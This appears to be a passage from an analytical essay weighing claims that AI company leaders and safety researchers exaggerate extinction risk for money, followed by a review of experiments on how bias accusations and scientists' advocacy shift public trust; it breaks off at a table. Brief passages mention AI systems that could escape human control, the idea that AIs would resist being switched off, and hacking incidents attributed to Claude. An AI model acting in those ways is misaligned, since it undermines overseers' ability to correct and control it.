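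The dates are the best part of his case, because a wish to sell chatbots cannot explain what Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said before they had any to sell. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei was debating how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in it.

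Alexander also describes a dispute inside OpenAI in 2017. Amodei, then an employee, had hired Page Hedley, a policy adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, executives then saw safety concerns as an obstacle to business.

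Some people have also given up or risked money to give warnings. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him 2 million dollars. Others shared Coxon's worry, and Fortune (2026) reports that as of July more than 1,300 employees of leading labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

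Few people would give up valuable shares to advertise a former employer's product. Those who leave may gain fame or a job at a campaign group, but a critic would have to show that this gain was worth more than the shares. The resignations are much weaker evidence of what researchers in general believe, because researchers who leave a lab and see no danger have nothing to announce, so the public hears mainly from the worried ones.

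The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that labs discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that companies that used the subject for marketing would not silence their own employees. This is a good objection to the idea of a coordinated campaign. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a company wants its chief executive to warn in general terms but does not want engineers to describe particular failures.

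Mowshowitz also quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. If the companies had hoped to win over the public, they failed, though the customers and investors who matter most to them may have reacted differently. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that when Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, its filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The company could tell investors this without warning that the process might kill them. The warning could make the boast more credible by sounding like reluctant testimony, but it would help the company only if it attracted more buyers than it frightened away, and nothing in the accusation establishes that it does.

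### Gaps in Alexander's evidence

Alexander claims that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, but he gives figures for only one mixed group, the respondents to the AI Impacts survey, whom he describes as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He cites their answers on extinction and notes that 72 per cent of them wanted more priority for safety research. These figures make it very unlikely that people worry only when a company pays them. To show that the two groups are equally concerned, he would need a separate figure for each.

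A smaller survey does separate industry staff from academics. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Industry staff were therefore slightly less worried than academics, the opposite of what the marketing theory would predict. But the difference is too small to rely on with only about 14 people in the industry group, which also included engineers from any company, not just those that issue warnings.

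Alexander's choice of independent experts is also open to question. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But he also reports that Hinton left Google to speak, so Hinton is better described as a former insider who gave up his job.

If Amodei, Altman and Musk went into AI partly because they feared it, the heads of AI companies are not a random sample of informed people. Their warnings in 2026 may add little evidence beyond whatever persuaded them a decade earlier. They also seem to have drawn on the same small circle of people. Amodei debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, in 2013, and Musk attended the first big AI safety conference. Their errors are therefore probably correlated, which makes their warnings weaker evidence than those of three independent experts.

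A sincere belief can become profitable. Altman remarked in June 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime there will be great companies". The remark is consistent, though some people take it as a joke. Somebody can fear AI, build a company because of that fear, and then find that a reputation for caution attracts staff and investors. If new evidence then justified lowering their risk estimate from 20 per cent to 5, they would have a financial reason to overlook it, and a statement from 2013 cannot show whether this has happened. Altman and Amodei's early statements therefore refute the claim that they invented their fears for money, but not the claim that money has made them slower to revise their estimates.

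### Rules that shut out rivals

Alexander says regulatory capture is the most popular of the corporate theories, and a passage he quotes from Altman gives it some support. Altman wrote in 2015 that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

Hot Air makes the accusation against Amodei, saying he wants "a very particular kind of government regulation". It says the rules would depend on auditors and institutes with ties to Anthropic, its investors and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long supported AI safety work. Amodei's proposals would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, and tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a model's release, and even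 its training or internal use. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Big companies can gain from such rules. An audit that costs 10 million dollars takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns 50 million. Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading companies most. A speed limit on self-improvement would have little effect on a start-up that has not automated its research but a large one on Anthropic, which had just told investors that Claude's help in building its successors gives it an advantage. Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. An accuser therefore needs to identify which provisions would exclude rivals. It is also fair to ask whether the government would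 license auditors who take money from Anthropic.

Other critics complain that Anthropic wants too little regulation. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, accuses the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In September 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices, part of which would have overridden state laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong national standard, and promised to revise the draft so that states kept a larger role. Mowshowitz answered that the draft did not set a very strong standard.

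Both complaints could be true, because a company might favour national rules that suit it and resist state rules that don't. But if supporting a law and opposing one both count as proof of capture, the accusation can't be used to tell a self-interested company from an honest one. The evidence about the draft bill is more specific, since a single lenient standard would save a large lab money, but it gives no reason to think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Frightened legislators tend to write strict laws, so a company that wanted lenient ones would have reason to play down the risk.

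Some critics of regulation make arguments that do not depend on anyone's motives. According to Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few hands. That could happen even if everybody involved were honest. It would be a drawback of the policies, to weigh against the harm they prevent, but it would not show how large that harm is.

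### Donors, salaries and careers

After Coxon's resignation, many users of X began attacking former employees and organisations that warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says they allege "a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign" that serves left-wing or globalist aims, or entrenches OpenAI and Anthropic. Hot Air similarly describes a safety movement whose groups fund each other and whose members have known one another for a decade.

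Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. A researcher whose donors fear AI has a conflict of interest. She would find it awkward to announce that the risk is negligible, and her organisation might close if she convinced the donors.

High risk estimates among safety researchers are still poor evidence that money has influenced them, because worried people are more likely to choose the work. Suppose 1,000 people finish a degree in machine learning and 100 of them fear a catastrophe. If 30 per cent of the fearful and 1 per cent of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 30 people who fear a catastrophe and 9 who do not. About 77 per cent of the recruits are fearful, even though nobody has changed their mind because of a salary. For the same reason, a survey of safety researchers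 cannot show that the danger is real.

Ambition would also lead many of these people elsewhere. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Kokotajlo also started a non-profit. Non-profits can rarely match the shares that a leading lab offers, so money explains why engineers stay at the labs better than it explains why these two left.

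In November 2026, the heads of CAIS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several groups that campaign for a pause in AI development publicly declared Anthropic unsafe. This is evidence against the accusation that Anthropic's money controls the safety movement, because a movement it controlled would be expected to spare Anthropic. It doesn't rule out the broader accusation that donors reward alarm of any kind. One could test that by looking for safety groups that lowered their estimates and checking whether their donors stayed.

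### Attention drawn from present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes advocates of "responsible development" who regard existential risk as a diversion from job losses and misinformation. One expert in Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about slow damage to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. Alexander rejects the claim that companies talk about extinction to keep plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers.

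The motive is partly plausible, since a company facing complaints about plagiarism would like to change the subject. But extinction is an odd choice, because it invites much stricter regulation than plagiarism does. A wish to distract would explain vague talk about the distant future better than it explains a request for regulators to have the power to block new models.

Discussion of existential risk could distract from other harms whether or not anybody intends it to. On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. They evidently discussed all three subjects, but these counts don't show how much time they would have spent on jobs if extinction had never come up. Even a proven distraction would not change the probability of a catastrophe. It would be a reason to divide attention differently,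 but to decide how, people would still have to estimate how likely and how bad each harm is.

### Accusations against people who play the risk down

Company heads, investors and chip makers earn more when AI develops quickly and governments don't interfere. Self-interest is therefore a much simpler explanation for an investor who plays down AI risk than for a chief executive who warns about it. Johnston claims that industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" are promoting the backlash against people who warn, and that their arguments have reached the White House. Johnston, who founded The Midas Project and signed the November statement against Anthropic, also has a stake in the debate.

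His charge is mainly about who spreads the arguments. An investor who pays to promote a sceptical essay has not necessarily paid anyone to write it, and the essay may be right. Similarly, when users of X "follow the money" behind safety groups, the funding they find doesn't prove that the groups' arguments were bought or are wrong. In both cases the money affects which arguments the public sees.

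Scepticism is common among people with no obvious stake in fast growth. A quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and most of those surveyed were academics. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. An investor's financial interests cannot explain why so many university researchers share his scepticism, though some of them may have research grants or hope to work in industry.

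Alexander observes in parentheses that Yann LeCun, who pioneered deep learning alongside Hinton and Bengio, runs a 3-billion-dollar AI company and says he isn't worried. But Field cites a 2023 post, written before LeCun founded that company, in which he put his p(doom) below 1 per cent. Alexander accepts early statements as evidence that Altman's fear did not come from OpenAI, and by that standard LeCun's lack of fear did not come from his company. LeCun was working for Meta in 2023, however, so that job may have influenced his view, just as Amodei's jobs may have influenced anything he has said since he joined the industry.

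LeCun and other sceptics in industry seldom lose anything by saying that AI is safe. People who depend on the opposite view would lose something by saying so, such as the director of a safety charity who came to think the risk negligible. Reassurance from such a person would deserve extra weight for the same reason that Coxon's warning does.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered how companies might exploit doubts about AI risk in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He compared AI with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, where industries had promoted doubt to delay regulation. He thought scepticism about superintelligence was mostly honest debate at the time, though some of it might be political. He worried that large companies could acquire a strong profit motive to play down the danger, and that they would probably succeed because the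 subject is so uncertain and there are so many sceptics to quote. He did not accuse particular people of lying. If honest sceptics are as common as he thought, there is little reason to suspect any one sceptic of dishonesty.

Alex Turner's comparison with tobacco goes further, because lawsuits brought out internal documents in which tobacco companies acknowledged dangers that they denied in public. Coxon's claim that AI executives hide their fear rests on his word, not on company documents. Researchers could also establish the harm of smoking by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so a person can doubt that one will without ignoring settled evidence. Several heads of AI companies also warn about their own products, unlike tobacco executives in the 1950s. The comparison would fit a company that publicly denied a serious danger its internal tests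 had revealed, but proving that would take similar internal documents.

### Accusations among people who worry about AI

People who take the risk seriously also question each other's motives. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

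Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories form an unusual coalition. They include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everybody, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

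When people with opposed interests agree, no single interest is likely to explain their agreement. But these people agree about a company's conduct, not about the probability of a catastrophe, on which Soares and Verdon hold nearly opposite views. Winning a Fields Medal also doesn't give someone special knowledge of Anthropic.

Readers can check some of the charges without trusting the signatories. Anthropic did revise its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version dropped the commitment to pause development on its own if safeguards were inadequate. The phrase "virtuous cycle" appears in its filing. The accusation of a "reckless attempt to amass power", however, attributes a motive that neither document establishes.

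A company that warns about a technology while racing to build it may not mean its warnings, or it may believe that others will build the technology anyway and that the most careful company should be first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, suggests self-deception when he describes a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That would be motivated reasoning by a company whose warnings are sincere.

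An exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of acts that seem inconsistent with being a cautious company. The list includes deals for 500 billion dollars' worth of computing power, the weakened policy, and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed hacking incidents by Claude on misconfigured tests. Amodei replied by citing the company's support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, its delay of the Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

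Mowshowitz agrees that these acts cost Anthropic a great deal, but Amodei himself notes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. For instance, the export controls on chips that Anthropic also supports reduce its suppliers' sales but hold back its Chinese competitors. To judge sincerity, outsiders would need to know the cost minus such benefits, which they can seldom calculate.

Accusations of recklessness and accusations of exaggeration affect risk estimates differently. If Anthropic exaggerates, a listener should give its warnings less weight, but if it is careless with a dangerous technology, the listener has reason to think an accident more likely. A critic who makes both accusations should say which one is meant to change the estimate, and in which direction.

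### Explanations that do not need a motive

Experts may also disagree about AI risk because they know different things or reason differently. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Many did not know the safety ideas. For instance, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share the same intermediate aims, such as not being switched off.

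The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

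Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers and people who think the danger absurd have little. Sceptics may therefore be less familiar with safety concepts because they already doubted the risk. Familiarity is also a weak predictor. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Safety researchers were less familiar with some of the machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less about how the systems work.

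Field's survey also included a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance kept people calm, the warnings should have worried them. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of his explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

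Self-selection is another problem, as Field acknowledges, because people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. The safety researchers came mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Every average Field reports for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. His results also show that "sceptic" is a loose label. While 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both opinions.

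Koçak and colleagues looked for where opposing arguments diverge. They used several language models to break what each guest said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. This produced 9,182 pairs, and in 82 per cent of them the two conclusions contradicted each other. Within those pairs, the models identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

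If speakers disagreed about all kinds of premise equally, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises. The results were quite different:

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Employment: share of premises | Employment: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
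| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how AI will develop, as two people with the same financial interests could. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

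These results do not refute accusations of bias, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. They studied what guests said to one interviewer, who had chosen the guests. The models also had to supply many unstated premises, including 42.5 per cent of those about values, so they may have missed some conflicts. The results do offer an alternative to the assumption that experts who disagree must want different things. But a motive could still influence the premises on which these experts disagree. Someone who wanted a reassuring or an alarming conclusion would find it much easier to choose a convenient forecast than to misstate a current fact that an opponent could look up.

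## How accusations and open advocacy change what audiences believe

A bias accusation can change people's minds even when it is weak evidence. Psychologists have measured the effect by showing people a scientist's claim, with or without an attack on the scientist, and comparing their opinions of the claim. Other researchers have tested whether scientists lose credibility when they campaign for a policy or reveal which party they support. Nearly all of these experiments concern medicine, climate change or general science news, so their results may not hold for AI.

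### Six ways to attack a scientist

Barnes and colleagues compared attacks on a scientist's character with attacks on his research. In their first experiment, 439 students at five American colleges read 24 items about science, 12 of them included only to disguise the purpose. The other 12 were claims about medicine, energy or climate, all invented or obscure so that no student would already have a firm opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma reported that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

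Each student saw six of these claims alone and six followed by an attack, of a different kind each time. The students then rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Their instructions were to judge the truth of the claim and ignore their opinion of the scientist. The effect of an attack is the difference between a student's rating of the attacked claim and the average rating of the same claim without an attack.

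A second experiment repeated the first with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table shows how far each attack moved opinion against the claim. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, the shift divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect.

| Attack | What people read about Dr Martinez | Shift among students | Shift among adults |
|---|---|---|---|
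| Flaw in the study | His study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that he fabricated some of its data | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fraud in an earlier study | Investigators found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
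| Weak credentials | His university had a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

In both experiments the first four attacks worked about equally well, with differences small enough to be chance. The last two had no detectable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected the missing control group to do more damage than any purely personal attack, because a flaw in a study always bears on its conclusion. They had expected fraud in the study itself to do the most damage, because it discredits both the scientist and the data. They suggest that one good reason for distrust may remove most of people's trust, so a second has little further effect.

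The shifts were moderate. One of the 12 claims had an average rating of 3.03, slightly in favour, when nobody attacked it. A shift of 0.59 would take that to 3.62, just past the midpoint of 3.5. For that claim, at least, a conflict of interest would leave the average reader roughly undecided, about as one would expect if readers simply stopped relying on the scientist's word.

Learning of the consultancy gave people no new information about the quality of the study. An accuser can therefore get about the same result by pointing out who pays a researcher as by finding a real error, usually with less work. Barnes and colleagues mention that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim that medical research is full of conflicts of interest, and they think the tactic may contribute to those sites' success.

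Barnes and colleagues suggest that doubts about competence had so little effect because people care more about a scientist's integrity than about ability. But the accusations also differed in how well supported they were. Official investigators had established the fraud, and the consultancy was a plain fact, whereas the sloppiness was an opinion among colleagues and the low standards were a matter of reputation. Readers may have responded to facts and ignored gossip. If so, the result applies more to accusations that cite a grant or a shareholding than to accusations that a forecaster secretly enjoys the attention. Both kinds are common in the AI debate.

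Some readers may also have failed to see why a control group matters. Barnes and colleagues doubt this, because the text presented the problem as a flaw and even adolescents can spot such flaws in other studies. But arguments about AI risk are often much harder to follow than the idea of a control group, so a layperson may find an attack on a forecaster's motives easier to use than an attack on the reasoning. Specialists may react differently, since scientists in an earlier survey that Barnes and colleagues cite said the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. However, people don't always judge by the criteria they report.

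### When the critic is the one with an interest

In public disputes, the person with the conflict of interest is often the one objecting. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how readers respond to such critics in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, using 16 short newspaper articles based on real findings from *Nature* and *Science*. Each article reported a scientist's claim and ended with another expert calling the findings "debatable". In half of the articles the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a producer of weight loss pills, and the other half gave no sign of one. The critic's field also varied, so either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist might object to the same claim about wildlife. Participants rated their belief in the original claim and their trust in the scientist who made it from 0 to 10.

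In a study of 105 Australian psychology students, participants believed a claim slightly more when its critic had a vested interest, as we would expect if people discount critics who have something to gain. Average belief was 6.06 when the critic had an interest and 5.67 when the critic had none (*d* = 0.21). Only students who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge responded to the critic's interest. In an online sample of 110 people from 22 countries, and in another of 105 Australians, the critic's interest had no significant overall effect on belief in the claim or on trust in the scientist.

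The third group also rated their trust in the critic, which fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when the article revealed a vested interest (*d* = 0.40). Their opinion of the claim did not improve. A newspaper that reports a sceptic's shares in an AI company might similarly make readers distrust the sceptic without making them more worried about AI.

Differences between the two designs may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Barnes and colleagues. In the foot powder example, the scientist with the conflict of interest was the only source of the claim, so readers who stopped trusting him had no reason left to believe it. In the newspaper articles, the critics gave no reasons for their doubts. If a critic's unexplained "debatable" had barely lowered a reader's belief, ignoring the critic would barely raise it again. We can't tell from the experiment how much the critics affected readers'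 beliefs, because every article included one.

The conflict of interest was also easier to miss, because Barnes and colleagues stated it in a separate sentence, while van Antwerpen and colleagues included it in the critic's job description. Some of the critics they described had no money at stake, only a commitment to a rival theory, which many readers would regard as ordinary scientific disagreement. When the third group was asked whether each critic had a conflict of interest, they answered correctly for about 12 of the 16 articles. Guessing would have produced about eight correct answers, so if people guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew whether the critic had a conflict only about half the time.

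Participants were better at recognising whether the critic worked in the relevant field, with nearly 14 correct answers, and the critic's field affected them more. In all three samples, people believed the claim 0.3 to 0.65 points less when the critic was a specialist in the subject. Barnes and colleagues found that training at a poor university did not hurt a scientist's credibility, so people may care less about where an expert trained than about whether the expert works on the question. If so, a remark that a critic of AI safety research has never worked on AI could protect a warning more than a remark about who pays the critic.

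### How people explain disputes between experts

Most people hear about conflicting estimates without any accusation of bias, and come up with their own explanation. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, studied these explanations using 56 forecasts on health, politics, terrorism, climate change, economics, crime and the environment. The forecasts covered periods from six months to 50 years. One was about whether Miami would be entirely under water within 50 years.

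Each of the 342 American participants rated one forecast from each of seven subjects. For each forecast, they rated how often they thought experts disagreed about it, how complex and random the events were, and how much the experts knew. They also rated the experts' competence, their willingness to admit uncertainty, and how far private interests or ideology affected them. Dieckmann and colleagues averaged the ratings for each forecast and checked which ones rose or fell with perceived disagreement, rather than asking participants to explain why experts disagree.

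People's explanations for expert disagreement depended on how much they thought they knew about the subject. Among those who claimed little or no knowledge, people who perceived more disagreement tended to rate the experts as less competent. Among those who claimed at least some knowledge, they tended to rate the experts as more biased, and bias was the only explanation included in the best model. Dieckmann and colleagues had expected people who knew a subject to blame its complexity, as experts often do. Only people who scored well on tests of number skills and reasoning did so, and they also blamed bias.

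Claiming to know a subject was not significantly related to these test scores. The people most inclined to see bias were thus those who felt informed, and the study did not check whether they were. It also cannot establish the direction of cause. People may hear that economists are biased and conclude that economists disagree with one another, or they may notice the disagreement and infer bias. Among people who claimed knowledge, perceived bias accounted for about a quarter of the variation in perceived disagreement, leaving most of it unexplained.

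Older studies had mixed results. In Finnish interviews about food additives, less educated people mostly said that scientific knowledge is hard to obtain, while more educated people pointed to self-interest. In an American survey on industrial health risks, 55 per cent of participants accepted every explanation offered, including incompetence, self-interest and lack of knowledge.

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) described a real dispute, over sea level rise, marijuana or dark matter, to 605 Americans and had them rate 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement. The answers fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. People who thought that scientists are influenced by the chance of promotion also tended to think that they are influenced by their political beliefs. An accuser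 who shows that a safety researcher has ordinary career ambitions may therefore also lead an audience to think that the researcher is an ideologue.

People who thought one group of causes was likely usually thought the others were likely too. In a second study, on dietary salt and nanotechnology, people with less trust in science in general were more likely to attribute a dispute to interests and values. The associations were modest, but they suggest that judgements about particular experts partly reflect an existing general attitude. Dieckmann and Johnson also describe German research in which people blamed motives more when a dispute was between an industrial scientist and a university scientist. Many disputes about AI risk are similarly between an employee of an AI laboratory and an academic.

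The studies suggest that people who follow AI closely may be more receptive to an accusation of bias than people who have barely heard of AI. This is worth testing, since none of the 56 forecasts concerned AI. People who already attribute a disagreement to bias are also less likely to think of the explanations that Field and Koçak and colleagues offer for disagreement about AI, such as different knowledge and different forecasts. The studies do not show that laypeople are wrong to suspect bias in any given dispute.

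### Scientists who recommend a policy

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they say what governments should do. John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this fear was justified in the summer of 2014. They had over 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as a member of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Kotcher said in Strelich's *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016) that the team wanted people to react to concrete examples rather than the "abstract notion" of a scientist taking part in policy.

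*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), an announcement by the journal's publisher, describes six versions of the post. In one, Wilson reported a recent finding, and in another he discussed the risks and impacts of climate change. In the third he gave the pros and cons of several policies, and in the fourth he called for action in general terms. In the last two he endorsed a specific measure, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants or building more nuclear power plants. Only the post about nuclear power damaged his credibility.

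Limits on coal plants are a specific position, and endorsing them did no harm, so the results do not fit well with the announcement's explanation that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific position. Controversy and surprise are both better explanations. Many people may not expect a climate scientist to campaign for nuclear power, and earlier research that van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) describe in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* supports the surprise explanation. In that research, scientists who tried to persuade lost trust only when this clashed with the audience's expectations, and they kept it if they were open about their aims.

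In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues varied whether a scientist gave only information, backed an uncontroversial measure or backed a controversial one. They did this for flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather, and also examined what motives people attributed to the scientist. Van Sebille and colleagues summarise this work and Kotcher's as showing that advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial.

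Their own experiment used a question from a Dutch website where experts answer the public's questions about the climate. In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults read an article by a fictional professor on why replacing garden tiles with plants is good for the climate. One version, of 331 words, gave only information. The other added about 90 words in which the professor said what he believed as a scientist, told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Half of each group saw a bar chart with the article, and the other half saw a photograph.

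Readers rated the professor as slightly more credible in the version where he advocated, although van Sebille and colleagues had predicted no difference between the two versions. The gap was small, with averages for all four combinations of text and picture between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale. The advocate scored higher mainly on questions about goodwill, such as whether he was sensitive, and no lower on competence. However, the advocacy did not seem to persuade readers, who felt no more inclined to make their gardens greener than those who read the other version.

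The small gain may have come from other parts of the added passages rather than the advocacy. They also acknowledged uncertainty and told a personal story, either of which could make an author more likeable. Both versions had the same title, which declared that removing all tiles was good for the climate, so even the neutral professor seemed to favour a conclusion. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, and most readers rated the author highly whichever version they read, which left little room for higher ratings. People less concerned about climate change tended to find the advocate a little less credible than the neutral author, while concerned people found him more credible.

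Joining a protest is a stronger form of advocacy than writing an article. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans. Some descriptions mentioned no scientist, some mentioned an environmental scientist who endorsed the protest, and some mentioned one who took part. Taking part did not reduce the scientist's credibility or that of environmental scientists in general. A scientist's support also did not turn people against drilling or increase sympathy for the activists, although Dablander and colleagues had predicted that it would do both.

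*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* points out that the experiment compared a scientist who protested with one who endorsed a protest, and included no scientist who stayed out of activism. It therefore could not show whether endorsing a protest had already reduced trust in both. The same paper describes a survey taken immediately before and after the March for Science, a series of American rallies in 2017. Liberals came to think better of scientists, while conservatives came to think worse of them. Opposite shifts like these can cancel out, so an experiment that reports only the average may miss them.

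People can also trust an advocate's honesty and still doubt her neutrality. In a survey that van Sebille and colleagues cite, 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans thought that climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Such advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. This may be harmless for a scientist who wants public support, but objectivity is an important part of credibility for one who wants the public to rely on a number such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A general credibility score that averages objectivity with goodwill can hide a drop in perceived objectivity.

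### Scientists who show their politics

Signs of party politics have done clearer harm. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg first examined, in *Politicized Scientists* (2024), posts by 97,737 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44 per cent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users.

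They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate five fictional scientists from 0 (not credible) to 10 (very credible). The profiles varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university. Each also had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made the scientist seem strongly Democratic, moderately Democratic, neutral, moderately Republican or strongly Republican. A separate group of 98 people mostly identified these leanings correctly. The table compares each partisan scientist's credibility with the neutral scientist's, split by the party respondents supported or leaned towards.

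| Scientist | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
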